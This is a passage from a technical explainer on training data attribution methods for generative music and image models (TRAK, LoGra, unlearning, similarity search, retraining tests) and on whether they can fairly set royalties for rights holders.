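Here φ is a shrunken gradient, Φ is the table of shrunken gradients for all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer for example i. ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian. The last factor lowers the scores of examples that the model already predicts well.

Park and colleagues average the results over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, to smooth out differences between training runs and handle duplicates better. The last step moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any score smaller than that amount to zero. This removes noise, but it would also change the payments. If three works score 6, 3 and 1, a threshold of 2 leaves them with 4, 1 and 0. If payments are proportional to scores, the first work's share rises from 60% to 80%, and the third work gets nothing.

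TRAK stores one compressed gradient per training example for each model. If each gradient has 4,096 numbers of four bytes each, 100,000 works take about 1.6 gigabytes per model. To score an output, TRAK computes its gradient on each model and takes dot products with the stored gradients. Most of the computation goes into training the extra models.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis, concludes that the linear approximation introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too much can destroy that separation. Separating the two groups isn't enough to set royalties, because each influential work also needs a share of the right size.

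The random matrix also becomes unmanageable for large models. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) calculate that it would take up 128 terabytes for a model with eight billion weights if each gradient were reduced to about 4,000 numbers. A layer's gradient is built from products of two short lists of numbers. Their method, LoGra, shrinks these lists before multiplying them, so the computer never has to form the full gradient, and the matrices take up only about one gigabyte. The attributor saves the small gradients to disk once and compares each new output's gradient with them.

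Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC on Llama 3, a language model with eight billion weights, using a billion tokens of text. The costs in the table assume their price of about $4 an hour for an A100, a type of graphics processor (GPU).

| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Disk space | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |
| GPU memory while scoring | 75 GB | 15 GB |
| Pairs of output and training passage scored per second | 12.2 | 79,004 |
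| GPU hours to score 256 outputs | 11,300 | about 1.7 |
| Cost per output | about $177 | about 3 cents |

LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC in the paper's smaller tests. Its first pass over the data would take about 59 GPU hours and cost roughly $240, and the disk space would cost about $75 a month at the prices given in the paper.

A billion tokens is a small part of the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3, and scoring one output against all 15 trillion would cost around $400 at the same rate. Music is more manageable, since the billion tokens make up about two million passages, and two million 30-second clips would cover nearly 300,000 songs. For a licensed catalogue of that size and a model no larger than Llama 3, computing cost is probably not the main obstacle to paying rights holders based on attribution. Storage needs are also falling. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026),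 a later method called LoRIF keeps 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024 and works on models with 70 billion weights.

### Models that remove noise

Diffusion models generate an image or a recording by removing noise in many small steps. During training, the developer adds a known amount of noise to a work, and the loss is the squared difference between the added noise and the model's prediction. A work's gradient depends on how much noise the developer added, so an attributor has to average over many noise levels.

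*Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023) adapts TRAK to diffusion models in a method called D-TRAK. The method averages each image's gradient over 10 or 100 of the 1,000 noise levels and reduces it to 32,768 numbers. Storing these takes about 131 kilobytes per training image, or 13 gigabytes for 100,000 images. The matrix used in place of the Hessian takes roughly another four gigabytes. Preparing the training set requires 10 or 100 gradient calculations per image. Scoring a new image requires the same number, followed by dot products with the stored gradients.

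D-TRAK replaces the training loss in TRAK with the squared size of the model's noise prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. The theory behind TRAK gives no reason to do this, yet the resulting scores agreed better with the results of retraining than scores based on the training loss did. Among blends of the two quantities in different proportions, the one equivalent to the real training loss did worst. D-TRAK with 10 noise levels also did better than TRAK with 100, using about a tenth of the computation.

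Zheng and colleagues say they have no satisfactory explanation for this. Without one, a D-TRAK score of 6 is hard to interpret, except that more influential works tend to score higher. The score no longer estimates a change in the training loss, so an attributor would have to convert it into some unit of contribution before using it to set payments.

### Works that score highly for every output

Gradient-based scores often rank the same few training examples highest, whatever the output. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) explain this geometrically in *RelatIF*. The dot product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, which measures how closely their directions agree. An example with a very long gradient can therefore score highly even when its direction has little to do with the output. Suppose song X's gradient has a length of 10 and a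 cosine of 0.3 with the output's gradient, while song Y's has a length of 2 and a cosine of 0.9. Leaving out the length of the output's gradient, X scores 3 and Y scores 1.8.

Large gradients often come from examples that the model predicts badly, such as mislabelled or unusual ones. Among 2, 4 and 9, the number 9 is furthest from the mean and has the largest gradient, so it has the largest influence on any output. That estimate is correct, because removing 9 moves the mean furthest.

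RelatIF divides each training example's influence by a measure of how much that example affects the model as a whole. One version uses the length of H⁻¹gᵢ, and another uses the square root of the example's influence on itself. Barshan and colleagues used both RelatIF and the ordinary influence function to list the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. Across the 50,000 places in each set of lists, the ordinary influence function produced only 4,869 different images, while RelatIF produced about 26,430.

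A simpler form of normalisation ignores the Hessian and uses only the cosine between gradients. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows that RelatIF ranks examples in much the same way when damping is heavy.

Normalising gives more plausible lists, but it changes what the score measures. The gradients for 2, 4 and 9 are 3, 1 and −4. Dividing each by its length leaves 1, 1 and −1, so 2 and 4 now count equally, although removing 2 moves the mean three times as far. Normalisation suits a royalty that rewards works especially relevant to one song, but not a royalty based on the leave-one-out effect. It also removes one obvious way to raise a score, which is to submit music with unusually large gradients.

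In music generators, normalising may not even spread the scores out. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, fine-tuned four music models on 30,000 ten-second clips and scored the clips against 480 generated pieces. They defined a clip's global influence as its average score across all the pieces. Global influence explained 11% to 40% of the variation in scores for plain gradient dot products and 14% to 65% for TracIn, but only 6% to 13% for LoGra and 2% to 4% for the standard version of TRAK. Chance would give 0.2%. These results suggest that under some methods the same clips' rights holders would be paid for almost every generated piece, though the percentages are not shares of money.

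Using the cosine instead of the dot product hardly changed the result. In the model where the global part was 40.3%, it fell to 40.1%. The global scores depended little on the length of a clip's gradient and more on how closely the gradient aligned with a direction common to the gradients of all the outputs. LoGra and TRAK probably reduce the effect because they adjust for curvature, which tends to be high in directions that many works share.

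Global influence also seems to be partly real. When Han and colleagues removed the 3,000 clips with the highest global scores and fine-tuned again, the generated pieces became less likely on average than after removing 3,000 clips at random. A clip may score highly for every output because it helped the model make music at all, which is arguably worth paying for. Han and colleagues propose splitting each score into a global part, a part shared by a group of similar outputs and a part specific to one output. A licence could then set a separate payment for each part, perhaps with a flat fee for global influence and a royalty for the rest. However, the groups would not match familiar genres. Two pieces in the same group shared a genre at most 20% of the time, compared with 8% by chance.

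### Fast encoders trained on slow scores

Even LoGra needs a gradient from the generative model for every new output. Distillation reduces this computation by running a slow attribution method on a limited set of outputs and training a small model to imitate its results. The small model, called an encoder, maps works and outputs to embeddings, placing influential works close to the outputs they influenced. Attributing a new output then takes only a quick search for nearby embeddings.

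Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) did this for images in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*. Their slow method, which combines unlearning with EK-FAC, takes two hours to score one generated image against 100,000 training images. They note that image services charge only 5 to 10 cents per image, so slow attribution can cost far more than the image earns. To train the encoder, they generated 5,000 images and ranked 10,000 likely training images for each, producing 50 million ranks. The encoder then took a few seconds per image.

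*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) does something similar for text. Its encoder ranks training examples by the cosine between gradients and runs 18 to 35 times faster than LoGra, depending on the size of the model from which LoGra takes its gradients. It stores as few as 512 numbers per example. Including set-up, it needed less computation than the less demanding version of LoGra after about 25,000 examples. Its accuracy drops sharply on unfamiliar kinds of data, which would be a problem for a musician working in a new style. An attributor would probably also have to retrain the encoder whenever the developer released a new model.

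The more serious problem for payments is that both encoders lose the size of each influence. The image encoder learns only from ranks, so it can't distinguish a fairly even split between catalogues from one in which the first should receive almost everything. The text encoder learns from cosines, which leave out gradient lengths, and it doesn't adjust for curvature.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that the total influence of the training data differed by many orders of magnitude between outputs. A scheme that divided the same amount among rights holders for every generated song would not reflect this difference.

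Another method, AirRep, might keep more of this information. According to Kachler and colleagues, AirRep trains an encoder on the measured losses of thousands of small training runs and combines the embeddings of several examples to capture their joint effect. That could help with catalogues, although the runs require a lot of computation up front.

A royalty scheme could also use a fast encoder to shortlist works and then calculate their influence with LoGra. This would recover the size of each shortlisted work's influence, but the rights holders of all other works would get nothing for them. Grosse and colleagues found that influence in language models was spread over many training passages, with no small group accounting for most of it. If music models are similar, a shortlist could leave out much of the training data's contribution.

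## Tracing by similarity, text matching and unlearning

An attributor can avoid most of this computation by comparing the generated song with the training works. Comparison needs no gradients and usually no access to the model, so a collecting society with copies of the works could do it without the developer's help. Unlearning requires access to the model, but it needs a gradient only for the generated song, plus a simple loss calculation for each training work.

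### Fingerprints and near-exact copies

Audio fingerprinting, which the app Shazam made popular, identifies a recording from a short sample. The software measures how loud each frequency is at each moment and keeps only the strongest peaks. It then pairs nearby peaks and stores each pair as two frequencies and the time between them. To identify a sample, it looks up the sample's pairs in a database. A few may match a recording by chance, so the software checks whether many of them match one recording with the same timing, which almost never happens by chance.

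Fingerprinting can identify a song in a noisy bar because background noise leaves most of the strongest peaks in place. It usually fails on a new performance of the same song because the peaks fall in slightly different places. *Exploring Musical Roots* (Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo, 2024) rules it out for generated music because generators don't usually reproduce the fine detail it relies on. A fingerprint match is therefore strong evidence of copying, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the model didn't learn from the song.

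### Matching text word for word

Exact copies are easier to find in text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, that traces a language model's output back to trillions of tokens of training text. The system uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. Because the list is sorted, the system can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part left to search, which takes only about 40 steps for a trillion positions.

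*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the steps. The system divides the output into tokens and, starting from each new word, finds the longest run of tokens that appears verbatim in the training text. It adjusts the runs so they don't split words, and discards any run that lies inside a longer one. It then retrieves the documents that contain the remaining runs and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the output.

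In one example, the output is a short biography of Celine Dion, and the matches include her date of birth and her 1988 Eurovision win. The matches show that the wording was in the training data. But many web pages presumably give these facts in nearly the same words, so the model would probably have written the same sentence if any one of those pages had been missing.

Small changes can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code in which the researchers had renamed the variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many other programs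 shared. Lyrics would suit this kind of search, but a melody stored as note names would stop matching after a change of key. Storing the intervals between notes would avoid that problem.

### Searching by embedding

An embedding search can find a song even after its key or tempo has changed, at least if the change is small. Barnett and colleagues tried it on VampNet, an open music generator that was trained on 795,000 songs and produces variations on a recording the user supplies. They collected five million three-second clips from the training songs and used two existing audio models, CLAP and CLMR, to turn each clip into an embedding. A database then takes milliseconds to return the clips whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to that of a generated piece. The search doesn't use VampNet's weights, so it would return the same clips for identical audio from any other generator.

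The scores reflect what people hear. In a listening test, 150 participants for each audio model heard a clip and chose which of two others was more like it. They chose clips from the highest similarity band over clips from lower bands 97.4% of the time for CLAP and 93.2% for CLMR. Both models usually found the original after a pitch shift of up to three semitones, but they often failed to find it after a tempo change of more than about 10%, although a human listener would easily recognise the song.

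Barnett and colleagues then generated 10,000 pieces. About 32% had at least one training clip with a CLMR similarity of 0.875 or more, the level of the highest band in the listening test. They conclude that small sets of songs strongly influenced these pieces. That conclusion assumes that a very similar clip must have influenced the output, which their own figures give reasons to doubt.

Real songs resemble one another about as closely as generated pieces resemble them. For an ordinary clip from the training set, the fifth most similar clip had an average CLMR similarity of 0.872, compared with 0.846 for the clip most similar to a generated piece. Some of the real clips' closest matches may come from the same song, which would raise their average, but similarity at this level can occur without a generative model copying anything.

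The search also missed a known influence. VampNet takes the user's recording as input, so that recording helped shape the result. Yet the median CLMR similarity between a generated piece and its input was 0.153, compared with 0.151 for two random clips.

In *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) built a harder test of embedding search, in which they knew which recordings the search should find. They fine-tuned three music generators on sets of one, three or six clips, where each set represented a melody, an instrument, a musician or a genre, producing 648 models. They then mixed the source clips with 228,000 unrelated ones and searched for the clips closest to each generated piece. With the best of four encoders, about 40% of the source clips appeared among the ten closest.

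That is far better than chance, but the result depended heavily on what the clips had in common. Averaged over all the encoders, the search found 47% of the source clips when they shared an instrument, 31% when they shared a musician, 24% for a melody and 10% for a genre. The share found also varied by generator. It was 49% for Stable Audio Open, whose outputs may simply stay closer to the source clips, and 14% for AudioLDM2. The musician test comes closest to a royalty dispute, and there the search missed more than two-thirds of the sources. Sources would probably be even harder to find for a commercial model, which should depend far less on any three of its millions of songs than a model fine-tuned on three clips depends on those clips.

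### Unlearning the output

Unlearning tries to measure dependence on a work instead of resemblance to it. The obvious procedure is to make the model unlearn one training work and see how much the output's loss rises. With 115,000 works, that would mean unlearning 115,000 times. Researchers therefore usually reverse the procedure. They make the model unlearn the output, then see which training works' losses rise most:

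score of work i = loss on work i after unlearning − loss on work i before

Unlearning moves the weights along the output's gradient instead of against it, which raises the output's loss:

new weights = old weights + F⁻¹ g_out / n

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the curvature of the loss. It keeps the weights that matter most for the training data from moving far, so that the model unlearns the output without losing its other abilities.

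The model with one weight, fitted to the numbers 2, 4 and 9, shows why the reversal works. Its weight is 5. If its output is again 6, the output's gradient is 5 − 6 = −1. The curvature is 1, so unlearning the output moves the weight by −1/3, to about 4.67.

| Training number | Loss before | Loss after | Unlearning score | True change in the output's loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.50 | 3.56 | −0.94 | −0.38 |
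| 4 | 0.50 | 0.22 | −0.28 | −0.38 |
| 9 | 8.00 | 9.39 | +1.39 | +4.00 |

The influence function gives the number 9 a score of 1.33, almost the same as its unlearning score. When the weights move only slightly, the change in a work's loss is roughly its gradient times that movement, or gᵢᵀ F⁻¹ g_out / n. This is the influence function with F in place of the Hessian, and swapping the two gradients doesn't change the result. Unlearning therefore shares many of the influence function's weaknesses, including its errors on very small datasets like this one.

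### Sony AI's study of 115,000 tracks

*Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (Choi, Koo and colleagues at Sony AI, 2025) applies this method to a diffusion model that generates up to two minutes of music from a text prompt. The researchers trained the model on 115,000 tracks, about 4,356 hours of music.

The researchers first checked the method on 40 varied training tracks. After unlearning each one, they ranked all 115,000 tracks by how much the model's loss on each had risen. A working method should put the unlearned track first, and with the best settings its average rank was 1.0. Short tracks had been padded with silence to the full two minutes for training, and when the researchers included this silence in the calculation, the average rank worsened to about 6,616, because for short tracks the model was mostly unlearning silence.

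This check corresponds to the case where a generator reproduces a training track exactly, which fingerprinting could already detect. It doesn't show that the method finds the right tracks for a new song.

For new songs, the researchers generated 16 pieces and compared the unlearning scores with those from other methods. The correlation was 0.46 with CLAP similarity and 0.32 with CLEWS, an embedding that Sony AI designed to recognise different versions of the same song. The highest correlation, 0.56, was with a method that compares activity inside the generator. The methods therefore differ substantially in which tracks they score highly. Choi and colleagues didn't retrain the model without the high-scoring tracks, so their results can't show which method is right.

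Unlearning one generated piece took about 20 minutes on an H100 GPU. Measuring the losses of all the training tracks then took around five hours on eight H100s, which Complete Music Update priced at about $250 per piece. At the same speed, measuring ten million training tracks would take those eight GPUs 18 days for each generated piece.

Press coverage in February 2026 made the technology sound more advanced. The "30% Beatles, 10% Queen" example came from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, and heise online's *Sony technology identifies original songs in AI-generated music* reported that the software could determine such percentages. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group's blueprint for AI music detection tech is promising* said unlearning could trace songs "even when nothing sounds alike". Sony AI's own *Protecting Creator's Rights in the Age of AI* (2025) says more cautiously that unlearning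 could help platforms trace which works shaped a song.

An attributor can turn any set of track scores into percentages, but the percentages depend on the conversion method. For one of their charts, Choi and colleagues used softmax, a standard method that exaggerates large differences. Applied to scores of 6, 3 and 1, softmax gives shares of 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%, while simple division gives 60%, 30% and 10%. The study does not show that either method's shares would match the tracks' real contributions.

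The coverage also combined two measurements. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group develops tech to track original music in AI-generated songs (report)* reports that Sony's system connects to the model when the developer cooperates, and otherwise compares the output with existing music. The second approach is a similarity search, so even an accurate percentage from it would measure only resemblance.

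### A retraining test on images

Three of the same researchers later took part in a much harder test on images. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) generated 20 images and used each attribution method to choose the 2% of training images that most influenced each one. They removed all the chosen images, up to 40% of the training set, retrained the model from scratch, and generated the 20 images again from the same random noise.

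If a method has found the images that matter to an output, removing them should change the output more than removing random images. The table gives the probability of this for a randomly chosen pair of results, averaged over four ways of measuring the change. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Small photographs | Artworks | Captioned photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of CLIP image embeddings | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
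| D-TRAK | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 |
| DAS, another gradient-based method | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| The unlearning method adapted in the music study | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 |
| MUCS, the new unlearning method | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |

In the image tests, the method behind the music study did little better than chance and worse than a simple embedding search. The images were at most 64 pixels wide, and Serrà and colleagues were comparing older methods with their own, so the music scores aren't necessarily this poor. But without a retraining test on music, there is little reason to assume they are much better.

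MUCS differs in three main ways. It continues to train the model on the original data while unlearning the output, and stops once the output's loss is close to that of an untrained model. It also uses the same 100 noise samples to measure every loss before and after unlearning. A diffusion model's loss varies a lot with the noise, so using different samples can hide the small change that unlearning causes. Without the shared samples, the results for captioned photographs fell by 19%.

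Finally, MUCS divides the change in loss by the sum of the losses before and after. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores 0.09. Dividing by the sum improved the results, but the score no longer measures how much a work's loss rose, so an attributor couldn't use it directly as the amount a work contributed.

Serrà and colleagues also acknowledge that unlearning an output doesn't establish that a training work caused it. Earlier experiments found a significant correlation between the two directions of unlearning, but results for individual works could still be wrong.

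Unlearning may be practical for whole catalogues. *Guda* (2026) proposes unlearning one group of training works at a time and comparing an output's likelihood under the original model and the altered one. This would need one altered model per catalogue, which an attributor could reuse for every new song. It would also measure the catalogue's joint effect directly, avoiding the errors from adding up scores for separate songs.

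### Influence shared between songs

A training clip may score high for one generated song only because it scores high for all outputs, or for a group of them. Han and colleagues split each score into global, group and specific parts. They first put the scores for every output on the same scale and subtract each clip's global score, which is its average over all outputs. They then sort the outputs into 12 groups with similar patterns of scores and average each clip's remaining scores within each group. Subtracting this group average leaves the part of the score that is specific to one output.

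Suppose a clip scores 4 and 2 for two outputs in one group, and 1 for each of two outputs in another. Its global score is 2. Its group score is 1 for the first group and −1 for the second. The score of 4 therefore consists of 2 for global influence, 1 for influence on the group and 1 for influence on that output alone.

The group part explained 11% to 24% of the variation in scores for TracIn and plain gradient products, and 3% to 5% for the standard version of TRAK, compared with about 2% expected by chance. To test whether these parts reflected real effects, Han and colleagues removed the 3,000 highest-scoring clips for each group and fine-tuned the models again. When they chose the clips by TRAK score, performance worsened most for the targeted group in all 12 cases for the smaller MusicGen model and in 10 of 12 for another generator, InspireMusic.

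Removing the clips with the highest specific scores also had a small effect. It made each token of the targeted pieces about 0.7% less likely in the smaller MusicGen model and about 2.3% less likely in the smaller InspireMusic model, relative to other pieces in the same group. The clips were only a tenth of the fine-tuning data, and the models had already learned from other music before fine-tuning, which probably limited the effect.

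The groups were only weakly related to how the music sounded. Two pieces in the same group had a similar timbre at most 28% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. On a map of CLAP embeddings, pieces of the same genre lay close together, while pieces from the same group were scattered. An embedding search would therefore probably miss whatever these pieces have in common. The removal test makes it unlikely that the groups are just noise in the scores, but Han and colleagues don't know what they represent.

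This makes it hard to pay for specific influence alone. When the researchers grouped outputs by genre instead, different clips replaced about half of the 50 with the highest specific scores under the plain gradient methods, and 22% to 36% under LoGra and TRAK. The choice of grouping could therefore determine who gets paid.

### Why a similar work may have had no influence

The numbers 2, 4 and 9 also show that an output may not depend on the training example it most resembles. A similarity search for the output 6 would rank 4 first, because it is the closest training number. But removing 4 would raise the mean from 5 to 5.5 and make the output more likely. The output depends on 9, which is further from 6 but pulls the mean up towards it.

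Something similar happens with real music. Han and colleagues cite Deng and colleagues' finding that some training pieces resembling an output had made the model less likely to produce it. They add that similarity did match influence for the most influential pieces, so a similarity search may still be a reasonable way to find candidates.

Stock chords and phrasing have the same effect. Suppose a generated blues song closely resembles a recording from 1995, but both draw on patterns that thousands of earlier songs share. If the training data includes enough of those songs, removing the 1995 recording would change almost nothing.

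Fingerprinting and text matching avoid much of this problem when the match is long and distinctive, because such a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. They can establish copying, although the model may have learned the passage from a duplicate that belongs to somebody else. An embedding search shows resemblance as measured by a particular encoder. Gradient methods and unlearning estimate how much an output depends on particular training data, but checking the estimates requires retraining a model.

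An attributor could check similarity scores more simply by also searching songs released after the model finished training. These songs cannot have influenced the output, so if they score as highly as the training songs, a high score is poor evidence that a work deserves payment for influence.

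## Checking attribution scores against retrained models

Retraining is the most direct way to check attribution scores. The least demanding test is whether a method finds training examples already known to matter. A stronger test is to remove the highest-scoring works, retrain the model and measure how much its behaviour changes. The strongest is to compare the method's predictions with the results of many models, each retrained on a different subset of the data.

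### Finding planted examples

A researcher can plant examples that should affect a model in a known way, such as images with the wrong labels, and check whether the attribution method gives them high scores. Yu and Liu ran a similar test when they searched for the clips used to fine-tune a music generator. This kind of test takes little compute, because nobody has to retrain the model once for every work. But planted examples tend to stand out, and a method that can detect a mislabelled photograph may still be bad at dividing credit among a thousand similar ballads.

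In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) built a more demanding version using ordinary text. They chose four grammatical patterns, such as the use of "himself" and "herself", and for each pattern removed every sentence in which their filter detected it. They trained one language model on all the text and another on what was left. If only the first model preferred a correct test sentence to an incorrect one, the removed sentences had probably taught it the difference. The researchers then used influence functions to find the ten training sentences with the highest scores for each such test, and counted how many contained the pattern.

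For the largest model, trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the best method reached 86% for sentences such as "there are few cars", but at most 51% for two other patterns and 30% for "himself" and "herself", which a simple keyword search found every time.

Facts were harder to check. To test whether a model had learned that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, the researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both places, along with many that mentioned only one. Across 3,221 facts found in Wikipedia, this lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. The full model got only 261 facts right that the filtered model got wrong. Even for those, at most 26% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. With one method, 66% mentioned only one half, and 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments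 on normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. A royalty scheme that normalised scores in the same way might overpay for very short works, such as jingles.

A sentence that mentions only Warsaw may still have helped the model learn the fact, so these results don't prove that the scores were wrong. The researchers also trained only one pair of models for each amount of text, so some of the differences within each pair may be due to chance.

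They ranked training sentences by the difference between their scores for the correct test sentence and for an incorrect counterpart. For two of the four patterns, scores for the correct sentence alone weren't enough. A royalty scheme would also lack this advantage, because a generated song has no incorrect counterpart. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions may pick out the wrong data and so lead to unfair compensation.

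### Removing the top-scored works

Retraining without the high-scoring works can show whether an unexpected source mattered. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this test for 15 grammatical patterns. They trained five small language models, each with different starting weights, on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 others with the highest influence scores (about 2.5% of the data), and retrained the model from scratch.

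Removing any 60,000 sentences could make a model worse, so they also retrained without 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and with similarly common words. Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for every pattern in all five models, by 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the high-scoring sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but removing those for a different pattern lowered it by only 0.3.

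This is good evidence that influence functions can find useful training data that doesn't obviously resemble the output. Removing the 60,000 sentences that keyword search ranked highest did less damage than removing the sentences with high influence scores. For the five patterns common enough to allow the comparison, removing the high-scoring sentences also did more damage than removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern itself.

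A method could pass this test and still divide money badly. Reshuffling the scores among the 60,000 sentences would leave the result unchanged, because the researchers removed all the sentences together. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show that scores predict the size of an effect. They add that influence functions may miss redundant sentences, which matter only if all of them are removed. A removal test would reveal such an omission only if the researcher thought to remove that group.

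The test was also expensive. It took 270 retrained models and about 5,700 GPU-hours, although each model had only 67 million weights.

### Predicting the results of many retrained models

The linear datamodeling score tests the whole set of scores, including the low ones. The tester chooses m random subsets of the training works, retrains the model on each, and measures the loss or log-probability of one output. The attribution method predicts each result by adding up the scores of the works in the subset:

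predicted result for subset S = sum of the scores of the works in S

linear datamodeling score = rank correlation between the m predicted results and the m measured results

Testers usually average this score over many outputs. A score of 1 means the method ranked all the subsets correctly, and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the real one.

Suppose a method gives works A, B, C and D scores of 6, 3, 1 and 0. The tester retrains the model five times, each time on a different pair of these works, and measures how much higher the output's log-probability is than under a model trained on none of the four.

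| Training works | Predicted | Measured | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 7 | 0.52 | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | 4 | 0.31 | 3 | 3 |
| B and D | 3 | 0.22 | 4 | 5 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.25 | 5 | 4 |

When there are no ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (m × (m² − 1))

Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the result is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

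A result of 0.8 is high for this field, but it doesn't measure calibration. If the method had given the four works scores of 98, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, the five pairs would be in the same order and the result would still be 0.8. But under a proportional payout rule, A's share would rise from 60% to 98%.

Random subsets also rarely leave out all of the works that can replace each other. If each subset leaves out 5% of the works, two near-duplicates are both missing from only about one subset in 400, so the test barely measures what the pair contributes together. A random subset will practically never leave out every song in a large catalogue, so checking payments to catalogues requires removing whole catalogues, as Zhang and colleagues did.

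### Differences between training runs

Retraining gives a clear answer only if removing a work changes the model more than chance does. If a tester compares one model trained with a song to one trained without it, the result combines the song's effect with any difference caused by the models' random seeds, which set the starting weights and the batch order.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how large the problem is in small image classifiers. They trained each model ten times with an image and ten times without it, and kept five late checkpoints from each run. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the training image had no effect. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05.

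When the starting weights varied, the average p-value was 0.33 for handwritten digits and 0.69 for photographs, so most of the measured effects could easily have been chance. When the starting weights stayed the same and only the batches varied, the averages fell to 0.03 for digits and 0.49 for photographs. Larger models were noisier. With a vision transformer, a more complex type of network, the average for digits was 0.79 even when only the batches varied. These experiments used only 150 digits or 500 photographs for training, and one song among 100,000 would usually matter much less than one image did here.

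Some pairs did have stable effects, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for those. They also found that a method's scores can be more stable than the effects they estimate, so consistent scores aren't necessarily correct. For digits, scores based on the cosine between gradients had an average p-value of 0.003 when the starting weights varied, compared with 0.33 for the real effects.

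Averaging over several runs reduces the noise. If results from the same data have a standard deviation of s, and the tester trains m models with the song and m without it, the standard error of the measured effect is

standard error = s × √(2/m)

Suppose removing a song raises an output's loss by 0.01 on average, and the loss has a standard deviation, s, of 0.1 across models trained on the same data. If the tester compares one model trained with the song to one trained without it, the standard error of the difference in loss is 0.14, or 14 times the effect. To reduce it to 0.005, half the size of the effect, the tester would need 800 models with the song and 800 without it.

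Removing works in groups helps much more. If a catalogue contains 50 such songs and their effects add up, removing all of them raises the loss by 0.5. The random difference between runs stays about the same, so comparing one model trained with the catalogue to one trained without it measures this increase with a standard error of 0.14. Training four of each reduces the error to 0.07. Real effects don't add up exactly, but a catalogue's effect should generally be much easier to measure than a song's, which is a strong practical reason to pay by catalogue.

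An average can still miss an example's effect on how much results vary between training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each trained model as a random draw from all the models that the same data could produce. They measure how removing an example changes the average result, the spread of results, or the whole distribution. In a small curve-fitting experiment, the example with the largest effect on the distribution was not the one with the largest effect on the average. Removing it changed the average only modestly but made the results much less predictable. A royalty based on the average effect would pay little for a work whose main contribution was to make training more reliable. That seems acceptable, since a listener hears songs from one model and probably doesn't care how other training runs would have turned out.

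### Near-perfect predictions for a single model

If a scheme pays for the influence on one particular model, the tester can keep the random seed fixed. *MAGIC* explains the advantage by splitting a method's average squared error into two parts:

average squared error = (prediction − average result)² + variance between runs

A better attribution method can reduce only the first part. Fixing the seed makes the second part zero, so in principle a method could then predict every retrained model perfectly.

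The method proposed in the paper, also called MAGIC, comes close to predicting the results of retraining. It works backwards through every step of training to calculate exactly how a tiny change in the weight given to each example would affect the output. To test it, the researchers removed random sets of 1% of the training data and retrained with the same seed. For an image classifier, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96, while the existing methods they tested scored only about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters that they had fine-tuned, MAGIC scored 0.97, and the existing methods did no better than guessing.

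MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, and its predicted losses nearly matched the actual ones, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC gave values of the wrong order of magnitude. A royalty scheme needs this kind of accuracy, and few other results in the field come close.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* repeated the test more thoroughly, with 300 retrained models for each share of data removed. For an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.91 when the researchers removed 1% of the data and 0.78 when they removed 5%. For a language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages, it scored over 0.99 in both cases. All standard errors were below 0.01.

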